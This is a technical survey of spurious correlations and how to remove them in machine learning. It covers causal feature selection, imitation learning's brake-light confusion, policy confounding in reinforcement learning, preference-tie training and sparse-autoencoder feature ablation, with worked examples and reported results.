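These selections approximated the true causes. For hospital mortality, the narrow selection contained 5 of 7,491 features, so it must have left out much that affects whether a patient dies. Under the theory, a model is stable if it uses all the direct causes, which is a much stronger condition than using an approximation of them. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but question how often its assumptions hold.

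Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied by examining three of the tasks where causal features had fared worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race as predictors of income, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were confounding the relations. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help practitioners much, because someone who selects features with the best available knowledge may make the same mistakes and get the same poor results.

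### How far a relation can weaken

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal features do win. The target is y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise, where x is causal, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 during training. A model using all the features did better when s was still 1 in the test data, and a model using only x did better when s was −1. (Read as a causal mechanism, the equation would make r a cause of y as well, so it is better read as describing an association that can change.)

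In the simplest case, with a single non-causal feature, a = b = 1, and independent features and noise that each have a variance of 1, the average squared errors are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²

causal feature only: 1 + s²

With s = 1, the error is 1 for the model that uses the non-causal feature and 2 for the model that ignores it. With s = −1, the errors are 5 and 2. They are equal at s = ½, so an unstable non-causal feature is still worth keeping as long as its association retains more than half its original strength. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes the same trade-off in a hypothetical example about lung cancer, where the non-causal model has lower error on familiar data but higher error once the correlations between features change.

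The formal argument for causal features concerns the worst case. Nastl and Hardt explain that when interventions on the features may be arbitrarily large, a model that uses all the direct causes minimises the largest error those interventions can produce. Under mild interventions, other models can have much lower errors. Using only causal features therefore protects against the worst case but gives up the accuracy that the other features would have added.

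Nastl and Hardt suggest why causal features may rarely have protected against changes between domains in their data. They argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest in all the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, because the probability of each label given all the features then stays the same, but it is not true in general. In the cow and camel example, every combination of shape, background and label occurs in all three places, so each place is a reweighting of the others, but the best rule for country A is nearly the worst where the classifier is used.

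### Learning when to use a spurious feature

Zuo and Wang argue that the best set of features depends on what has changed. They focus on cases where some causes are missing from the data and a non-causal feature acts as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a missing cause. In their main example, C₁ is a cause nobody can observe, C₂ is an observed cause, and X is the proxy:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

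X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the causes and noise terms have a variance of 1. Predicting Y from C₂ alone gives an average squared error of 2. Adding X, a noisy proxy for C₁, reduces the error to 1.5. If the noise in X grows after training, the error of the model that uses X rises. That model is still more accurate than the one without X while the variance of the noise is below 3, but becomes less accurate once the variance exceeds 3.

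Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, learns when to make the switch. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input feature.)

1. Fit a separate predictor for each candidate subset of features, using the pooled training data.
2. In each training environment, measure the error of every predictor and summarise the inputs, for example by their averages, spreads and correlations.
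3. Train a selector to choose the predictor with the lowest error from the summary alone.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the selector chooses, or a weighted average of several.

The selector can work because different changes often affect the inputs differently. Extra noise in X increases its variance and weakens its correlation with C₂, and both effects can be detected without labels. But extra variation in the hidden cause C₁ changes the input distribution in exactly the same way as extra noise in X, while making X more useful instead of less. No rule based on unlabelled inputs alone can choose correctly in both cases.

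Zuo and Wang tested the method on two years of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment and predicting demand from four weather measurements. The method had an average squared error of 33.78, slightly better than the 35.08 of ordinary regression on all four measurements. Invariant causal prediction found no causes, so it predicted the same demand for every hour and had an error of 47.44. A contextual predictor, a more flexible model that adjusts every coefficient to the day's summary, had the lowest error, 30.37.

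On census data from 51 states and territories, the new method, the contextual predictor and ordinary regression had errors too close to distinguish (0.614, 0.613 and 0.617, respectively). But the contextual predictor's flexibility made it risky. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary with a fixed one, the predictor's error rose to 1.18, mainly because Alaska lay far outside the range of the training states, while the new method's error stayed at about 0.615. For these data, they used a version of the new method that weights each feature within a single shared model and can only shrink that model's coefficients.

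These gains are modest. The theoretical guarantee covers only the version with separate predictors and assumes new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. The method also needs some training environments in which the proxy fails, because without them the selector can't learn that dropping the proxy ever helps.

Whether to keep a non-causal feature therefore depends on whether its relation with the target is likely to hold. High blood pressure is an effect of diabetes, but the physiology that links them is unlikely to reverse between populations, so a model that predicts diabetes should probably use it, especially when the table leaves out many of the causes of diabetes. Dropping the surgeons' ink marks is sensible because they are known to be absent when the model is used. Dropping a feature is also sensible when nobody can predict how its relation with the target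 will change and a large error would be harmful. Keeping a spurious feature while its relation holds is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents.

Environment-adaptive selection would not solve the cow and camel example. Background predicts the animal better than shape does in both training countries, so the selector would learn to keep background and would be right 10% of the time in the new setting. Shape and background agree in 70% of pictures from country A, 65% from country B and only 30% from the new setting. This drop can be seen without labels and suggests that a feature has failed, but either feature could have caused it. A few dozen labelled pictures from the new setting would be enough to find out which.

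## Removing spurious cues while training policies

When a policy drives a car or plays a game, its actions affect the inputs it receives later, whereas a classifier of animal photographs has no effect on which photographs it receives next. The policy's actions can therefore break a correlation that held in the training data, as tends to happen when it imitates an expert, or create a new one, as tends to happen when it learns by trial and error.

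### Learning to brake from a brake light

The simplest kind of imitation is behavioural cloning, which trains a model on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's actions from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the network that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. The network that can't see the dashboard drives well.

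The recordings don't expose this mistake. Suppose, for example, that the driver brakes for 20 frames in every 200, in one unbroken stretch, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of the stretch and the first frame after it, so it is right 99% of the time. A rule that brakes for pedestrians but is wrong on 3% of frames scores lower. But when the cloned policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses another name for this, the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to traces of past actions.

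*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) uses the do-operator to describe the mistake. In the calculation above, the driver is braking in 95% of the frames where the light is on. If somebody else switched the light on, the driver would still brake only 10% of the time. Ordinary cloning fits the 95% figure, but a cloned policy should match the 10% figure. The paper leaves methods for matching the 10% figure to future research.

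De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of several standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. In the games, they printed a symbol for the last action on the screen. Policies with this information predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, and some never did. In Pong, the extra information improved prediction but lowered the score. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. Showing the model the car's past positions improved its predictions of held-out driving, but collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49.

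### Finding out which inputs the expert used

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then test the policies:

1. Treat each of the *n* input variables as a possible cause of the expert's action. This gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, or 32 for five variables.
2. Train one network that receives a candidate graph together with the inputs, and hide every variable that the graph leaves out. Drawing graphs at random during training produces a policy for each of them.
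3. Test the candidates, either by asking the expert or by acting. To ask the expert, run a mixture of the policies, find the situations in which they disagree most, and ask what the expert would do there. To test by acting, run individual policies and record the reward each one earns.
4. Use the results to fit a score with one weight per variable, and keep the graph that scores highest.

In the driving example, the candidate policies disagree when a pedestrian steps out and the brake light is off. The expert's answer in that situation is evidence against every policy that relies on the light alone. By concentrating on such disagreements, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert repeatedly labels situations the learner encounters.

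The two tests apply different criteria. Asking the expert is an intervention, because the experimenter sets the situation and observes how the expert's action changes. Testing by acting uses the outcome, so it finds the inputs that help a policy earn reward, which may not be the ones the expert used. It can fail if the test drives are too easy. For example, if no pedestrian ever steps out, a policy that never brakes earns full reward. Both tests need inputs that are already separated into meaningful variables. A score that adds up one weight per variable can also miss a variable that helps only in combination with another.

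In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary a system's starting state, which experimenters can usually control. Their algorithm uses this variation to decide which variables to hide from the policy, and it doesn't need further expert queries, a reward or a causal graph. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm never hides a variable that influences the expert, so its only possible mistake is leaving spurious variables in.

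*GABRIL* (2025) instead records where the human expert looks and uses this gaze data during training to shape what the network represents. Providing the data takes no extra effort from the expert, but gaze is only evidence of attention, so a driver who often glances at the dashboard could make the brake light look relevant.

### Habits that a policy creates for itself

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe how such a policy can create a spurious feature that was not there when training began, an effect they call policy confounding.

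The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A green or purple signal tells the agent which goal to reach. The agent can always see its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, a penalty of 1 for reaching the wrong one, and a small penalty for each step.

An agent that wanders at random needs both its location and the signal to predict its reward. Once it has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, its location reveals what the signal was. The agent can then forget the signal without losing any reward.

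Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then tested them with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents performed worse because those that slipped could no longer choose the correct goal. They failed on paths that were also possible in the original maze.

The formal definition compares observation with intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state *s* that the agent uses. The policy confounds this representation if, for some action *a*, the reward or the next observation differs between

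Φ(s) and do(Φ(s))

On the left, the agent has reached the location by following its policy, so an agent on the upper path is always looking for the green goal. On the right, somebody has placed the agent there, so it could be looking for either goal.

Suau and colleagues also prove that predicting rewards under one fixed policy never takes more variables than predicting them under all policies, and can take fewer. In the extreme case, an agent that never moves needs no inputs. A preference for short descriptions would therefore encourage relying on cues that hold only under one policy, since "location" is a shorter description than "location and signal".

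### How the advantage function weakens a habit

Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that a common component of reinforcement learning reduces policy confounding. In the paper's example, an agent starts near a key at the left end of a corridor, with a door at the right end. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it. A trained agent always fetches the key first, so being next to the door comes to imply having the key. An agent that relies on location alone will fail when it starts next to the door without the key.

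Many methods train a policy by taking a sample of its actions and making each action more likely in proportion to a score. One possible score is the Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Another is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

V(Φ(s)) is the average value of all states that look the same to the agent. For an agent that sees only its location, the states with and without the key look the same, so V averages over both. Suau calculated the scores for moving right when the agent is next to the door. The Q-value is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

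| How often the policy takes the best action | Chance that the agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, each routine success strengthens the habit of moving right by the full amount, while moving right without the key scores 0 and so produces no correction. With advantages, a routine success changes almost nothing, and the rare failure produces a strong correction. Suau proves that this holds generally:

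A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how common this state and action are among those that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. The more common a combination is, the smaller its factor.

In experiments with this corridor, the maze and a third simple grid, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered environments, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. Suau also changed the remembered signal in the maze to see whether the agents' actions changed. After 100,000 training steps, the Q-value agents ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while the advantage agents used it throughout.

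The agents in the 2023 maze experiment were also trained on advantages, but they failed on the ice. Suau suggests they failed because most versions of PPO, their training algorithm, rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes the effect. In the new experiments, rescaling did make agents fail in the altered corridor.

The advantage function helps because real updates use small batches of experience, which may contain few or no rare states. It doesn't test for causes, and Suau points out that subtracting V doesn't change the update on average. Larger batches also helped Q-value agents in two of the three environments, but made little difference in the maze.

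The agent must sometimes meet a case where the habit fails, though nobody has to identify the spurious feature. Once the agent takes the best action 90% of the time, it arrives at the door without the key on fewer than one visit in a thousand. The advantage agents in the maze also kept using several routes, so varied experience may explain part of their success. All three environments were built to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

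### Rewarding an agent for testing its own model

If an agent's usual behavior keeps it from encountering informative cases, designers can reward it for seeking them out. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, do this to improve a causal model of the environment. Their analogy is a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Someone who never leaves the farm could learn to predict sunrise from the crowing, but would discover the mistake by moving out of earshot.

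Their method alternates between learning and testing:

1. Record what happens as the agent acts, and fit a model that predicts each variable from the previous values of the others. Strong links in the model become arrows in a causal graph.
2. Choose an arrow to test. If the model claims that one variable raises another, reward the agent for making the first as high as possible while the second is as low as possible.
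3. Train the agent on this reward, add its new experience to the data, and fit the model again.

Random exploration is often not enough to expose a spurious feature. In one example, a noisy feature predicts the reward in two places, while a second feature predicts it perfectly in one place and is useless in the other. To reach the place where the second feature fails, the agent must choose the same action about *n* times in a row. A random agent has about a 1/2ⁿ chance of doing this, which for *n* = 20 is roughly one in a million. The model therefore learns to use the second feature. An agent that deliberately goes to the other place can correct this error.

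Volodin and colleagues define the correct graph as the one with the smallest prediction error under the worst policy:

G* = argmin_G max_π L_π(G)

This method resembles minimising the worst group's loss, with the agent's possible policies in place of the groups. The criterion therefore combines intervention with reliability across policies. In a grid world, the method produced better causal models than random exploration or an agent trained on the ordinary reward.

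The designer supplies the variables by hand. If an important one is missing, there may be no single correct graph. Volodin and colleagues give an example in which two different states look identical, so the best prediction of what comes next depends on how the agent usually reaches them.

### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on success

A robot trained by imitation can also lose a spurious cue if somebody removes the demonstrations that taught it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, choose these demonstrations by estimating how each one affects the robot's success:

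1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it a number of times, and score each run 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For every action in these runs, estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's choice of that action.
4. Add up each demonstration's contributions, counting those to successful runs as positive and those to failed runs as negative.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

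Step 3 uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. This avoids retraining the policy once for every demonstration.

In the bookshelf task, a robot arm had to pull out a particular book, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Each motion appeared equally often in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls mostly appeared against a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, which made the top book fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of runs. After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, the success rate was 84%.

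Each rate comes from 25 runs, so the robot succeeded 11 times before retraining and 21 times after. The improvement is probably real, but an approximate 95% interval for it runs from 16 to 64 percentage points. All the tests used a white background, so they don't show how the retrained robot would behave against another colour.

Two other ways of choosing demonstrations did worse. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones, and the classifier appeared to associate failure with the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the white background that had misled the robot. Methods that favoured consistent demonstrations hardly helped, because the horizontal pulls were more consistent.

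CUPID scores demonstrations by their influence on the outcome, without a label marking the background as spurious. But the experimenters choose the test conditions and define success. If they had tested the robot only on books with nothing on top, the horizontal pull would have worked every time, and CUPID would have given high scores to the demonstrations that taught the shortcut.

The dependence on test conditions can also be useful. In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up first. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding, and the trained robot always slid the bin. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, and the robot failed every time. CUPID traced these failures to the demonstrations behind them, and the retrained robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. Somebody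 still has to choose how many demonstrations to remove, and calculating the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy.

### Penalising tool calls that the task does not need

An AI agent that calls external tools can pick up a spurious cue and still answer correctly. It might run a pointless web search, ignore the results and solve the problem anyway. Training that rewards only the final answer does little to discourage this behavior.

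Yang and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, such as a line naming a web index as the source. They then added the same cue to maths problems, where search does not help.

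| Cue added in training | Maths test | Searches with / without the cue | The same, after training with the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Web-index line | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| Instruction on answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Instruction on answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
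| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | 0.1% / 0.0% |

The last column shows the effect of their remedy. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not answer the question correctly without the tool. The agent's reward is then

1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary call

A correct answer with two unnecessary calls therefore scores no higher than a wrong answer with none. The judge decides whether each call was necessary, and this takes knowledge of what each question requires, but not a list of spurious cues.

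The agent could learn to avoid a useful tool if the judge is wrong. Suppose the agent answers 80% of some type of question correctly with one search and 35% without searching. If the judge wrongly calls the search unnecessary, the average reward for searching is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.35 for guessing.

The results can't rule out a similar problem even with a good judge. Yang and colleagues report the effect of the extra reward only on maths problems, where search is never needed, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would get the same near-zero rates. They also say accuracy was at least as good as in training without a cue, but on DeepMath problems with the web-index line it was 55.2% with the extra reward, compared with 59.0% for an agent trained without any cue.

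The agent did not learn every cue. Adding cues that suggested code to the maths problems in training led to few unnecessary uses of code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's competence, because its accuracy during training hardly changed on maths but rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions. The wording of the cue also mattered, since cues that suggested code had little effect even when attached to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer.

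The effect also depended on how strongly the cue correlated with factual questions. When 80% of the training questions with the answer-format cue were factual, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 percentage points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. Each condition was trained only once, so the exact threshold could be due to chance, and the evidence for the link with competence comes from a single pair of tools.

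### Pairs that differ only in the spurious feature

Language models also learn spurious cues from human preferences. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. If the better responses usually contain more emojis, the model may learn to prefer emojis. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not help, because they will have the same correlation. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in three robot tasks, where it persisted even with large numbers of comparisons.

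One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. Each response in a tie is marked as better half the time, so the model gains nothing by preferring either. In the cow and camel example, this is like showing a learner the same cow on grass and on sand and marking neither picture as more cow-like.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties to use when training on all of them would cost too much. Let *m* be the margin, which is how strongly the model prefers one response in the tie to the other. For the simple models in their theory, the push that a tie gives during training is proportional to

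tanh(m/2)

This is 0 when the model has no preference, so the model learns nothing from a tie in that case. It is 0.46 when *m* is 1 and 0.96 when *m* is 4.

Their more exact selector estimates both the size and the direction of each tie's effect on reliance on spurious features, because some ties increase that reliance. It ranks ties by this estimate, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. The faster selector takes the ties with the largest margins in absolute value. They prove that this is the best choice on average for selectors that use only the margins, if the spurious differences in the ties follow a particular bell-shaped distribution.

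The researchers tested both selectors on a language model with 1 billion parameters. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, apart from some random variation, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, were only correlated with the answer. In the other task, the better response was the safer one, which usually had more emojis. The researchers reversed these correlations for the test. With 500 ties in the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% when selecting by margin and 74.6% when choosing at random. In the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The selector that needs less computation did about as well as the other on hotels and better on emojis.

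Two responses count as a tie if they differ only in spurious features, because the model's preference should be invariant to those features. Which ties to use then depends on how they influence the model's reliance on spurious features. Whoever writes the transformation that turns one response into the other, for example by deleting all the emojis, has to know which features are spurious. The invariance penalties described earlier instead compare environments and don't need anyone to name the feature.

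If the transformation changes something that matters, the model learns from the tie to ignore it. For example, shortening an answer to counter a bias towards length could delete a warning the reader needs. Selecting by margin could make this worse, because a good model would strongly prefer the answer with the warning, so the selector would be especially likely to pick that faulty tie. Moya and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks whose spurious features they controlled, but acknowledge that natural data will need transformations that preserve response quality.

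### Why weakness would not replace these filters

None of these methods measures a policy's weakness or uses it to filter out spurious cues. Bennett used weakness to choose among trained generators, but his test data had no spurious feature to remove.

Weakness also seems unlikely to serve the same purpose. In the maze, an agent that follows its location and an agent that remembers the signal each choose a single action in every situation, so they tie under Bennett's permission count.

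Two of the successful repairs can also change the count in opposite directions. If an agent may either search or not search on a maths problem, it has two permitted actions, and that context has a factor of 3. Training it never to search there reduces the factor to 1, so the necessity reward makes the policy stronger. Tie training can raise the factor for a pair of responses from 1, when the model accepts only the one with emojis, to 3, when it accepts both. Choosing by weakness would therefore favour tie training and oppose the necessity reward, although both remove a spurious cue. The repairs differ because both responses in a tie are acceptable, while searching on a maths problem wastes effort, and a person or a judge model had to supply that information.

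## Finding and removing spurious features inside a trained network

The filters described so far act during training. If a network has already learned a shortcut, researchers can look for it among the network's internal features. An internal feature is a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. For example, the pattern that detects grass in a picture is an internal feature, as distinct from the grass itself, which is a feature of the picture. Researchers find these internal features, change each one to measure its effect on the output, remove those they judge spurious, and retest the network on data where the correlation no longer holds.

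### Information that is present and information that is used

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a network's activations. If a probe can predict the property, the activations contain information about it, but the network may not use that information.

A classifier can have access to a spurious feature without relying on it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained two linear probes to predict profession from the same layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, so gender information was available to both. The first probe learned from biographies in which gender always matched profession, and on a balanced test its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The second learned from balanced biographies, and its answers matched gender 49.4% of the time, which is about chance.

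To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and watch the output. Removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average value, is called ablation. Single neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

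x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the network, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so most features are zero on any given text. The dictionaries had 64 times as many features as x has entries, and the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in x.

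The effect of a feature on some measure m of the output is the change that ablation causes:

effect = m(x | do(fᵢ = 0)) − m(x)

For the classifier, m was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when a feature is ablated, m rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an effect of about 0.4. Ablating every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from the slope of m at ten points between each feature's actual value and zero.

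### A profession classifier that had learned gender

Marks and colleagues called their editing method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set had only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the labels perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

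1. They estimated how much each feature affected the biased classifier's answers on the training biographies, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. They read examples of ordinary text that activated each feature most strongly, together with the words whose probability changed most when it was ablated.
3. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One of these responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse".
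4. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still ablated.

| Classifier | Answers match profession | Answers match gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

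Because the groups are equal in size, the first two columns also give the accuracy for people who fit the training pattern and for those who don't. The original classifier was right about 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. Ablation changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell because the classifier could no longer rely on gender. The classifier trained on balanced data scores about the same on them, at 92.4%.

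Choosing features by human judgement also worked as well here as choosing them with labelled data. When Marks and colleagues used gender labels to find the 55 features that most affected gender predictions on the balanced set, and ablated those, average accuracy was again 88.5%. When they used neurons instead of autoencoder features, they could interpret almost none of them, and even ablating 55 neurons chosen with the balanced labels gave only 75.5%.

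Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works without knowing the unintended signal in advance. This test is weak evidence for that, because they planted the signal and then judged the features themselves. Gendered pronouns and names are also unusually easy to recognise. Someone judging features who didn't know about hospital scanners might see nothing wrong with one that responds to a particular scanner's noise.

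### Where the verdict comes from

In the training biographies, the labels "professor" and "male" apply to exactly the same people. Someone who wanted to predict gender from these data would train the same classifier, find the same 67 features and measure the same effects, but would then ablate the features for nursing and academia. Ablation can therefore identify which features the classifier uses, but deciding which of them are spurious requires knowing what the classifier is meant to predict.

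*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given the texts that activated a feature most and the words the feature promoted, the model rated the feature's relation to gender and to profession from 0 to 4. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. These values may overstate the agreement, since the researchers had adjusted the prompt by studying disagreements on 60 hand-labelled examples.

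A version without the language model judge trains a probe to predict gender and ablates the features that contribute most to the probe. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so the simpler version is a reasonable substitute for comparing autoencoders. But it needs gender labels, so someone must already have decided that gender is the spurious feature.

Automated judges can be much more permissive than experts. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a large language model each assessed whether 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists accepted 138, the model accepted 286, and both accepted 103. The model found 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but they rejected 64% of the features it chose. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.31. In the final workflow, a psychologist checks the model's labels and refers uncertain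 cases to a panel. The study assessed whether features were valid, not whether they were spurious, but a similar error rate in SHIFT would mean ablating many features that the classifier needs or leaving many spurious ones in place.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies an automated judge to a problem similar to the cow and camel example. It breaks the last four layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into 4,096 components and describes each with a few concepts. GPT-5-mini then rates from 1 to 5 how strongly each description relates to "background" or "location", and the method sets every component rated 3 or higher to zero before testing on pictures of water birds and land birds. The researchers chose the background as the feature to remove, which suits a classifier of birds but not one of habitats, and used the language model only to identify the components related to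 it.

*UNMASK* changes the input instead of the activations. One language model proposes surface patterns. For each pattern that predicts a label, another rewrites real examples to remove the pattern while trying to preserve the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls, the classifier was using the pattern. In one test, two classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but neither classifier relied on this pattern. Three other patterns affected the language model BERT but not its successor RoBERTa.

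On film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment patterns that could be tested had a significant effect on the classifier. *UNMASK* treats this as the right outcome because sentiment words are central to the task. However, the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so an editor could replace "great" with "excellent". The result shows that the classifier didn't depend on those particular patterns, but it may still have depended on sentiment words in general. The audit of edited examples was reassuring, since 94 of 100 kept their correct label.

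### Tests on larger models

SHIFT's first test used a model with 70 million parameters. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the profession task on Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. (They also report Pythia-70M, but their SHIFT results there match the 2024 figures to the decimal although they list 49 features instead of 55, so these look like copied figures and not a replication.)

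| Method | 2B model: average accuracy | 2B model: worst group | 9B model: average accuracy | 9B model: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Sparse probing | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
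| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |

Ablation alone did far less for these models than for Pythia. The score that Karvonen and colleagues use makes the comparison easier:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

By this measure, ablation closed 86% of the gap on Pythia, but only 13% on the 2B model and 25% on the 9B model. Most of the improvement on the two larger models came from retraining the final classifier, a step that Marks and colleagues called optional. Gender accuracy on these models had already fallen to 51.6% and 52.8%, so a remaining gender signal doesn't explain why ablation closed so little of the gap. More likely, ablation had removed some information about profession or shifted the balance between the two answers, and retraining let the classifier adjust.

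Simpler methods also came close. A concept bottleneck gives the classifier only a biography's similarity to each of a list of chosen concepts. The 2024 version used 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", none of them gendered, so a person had again decided what was relevant. On the 9B model, this method did slightly better than retrained SHIFT for the worst group. So did sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few autoencoder features.

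Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, ranks features by regression on recorded activations, then has a person pick out the gendered ones. It took 107 seconds on the 9B model, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time spent interpreting features. But regression finds associations, not necessarily causes. When used to trace connections inside GPT-2, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, which Yin and colleagues consider a spurious link from the training text. The ranking is safe for choosing which features to examine, provided that ablation and retesting follow.

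Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical of autoencoders in general. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they found that autoencoders looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simple baselines without them achieved similar results.

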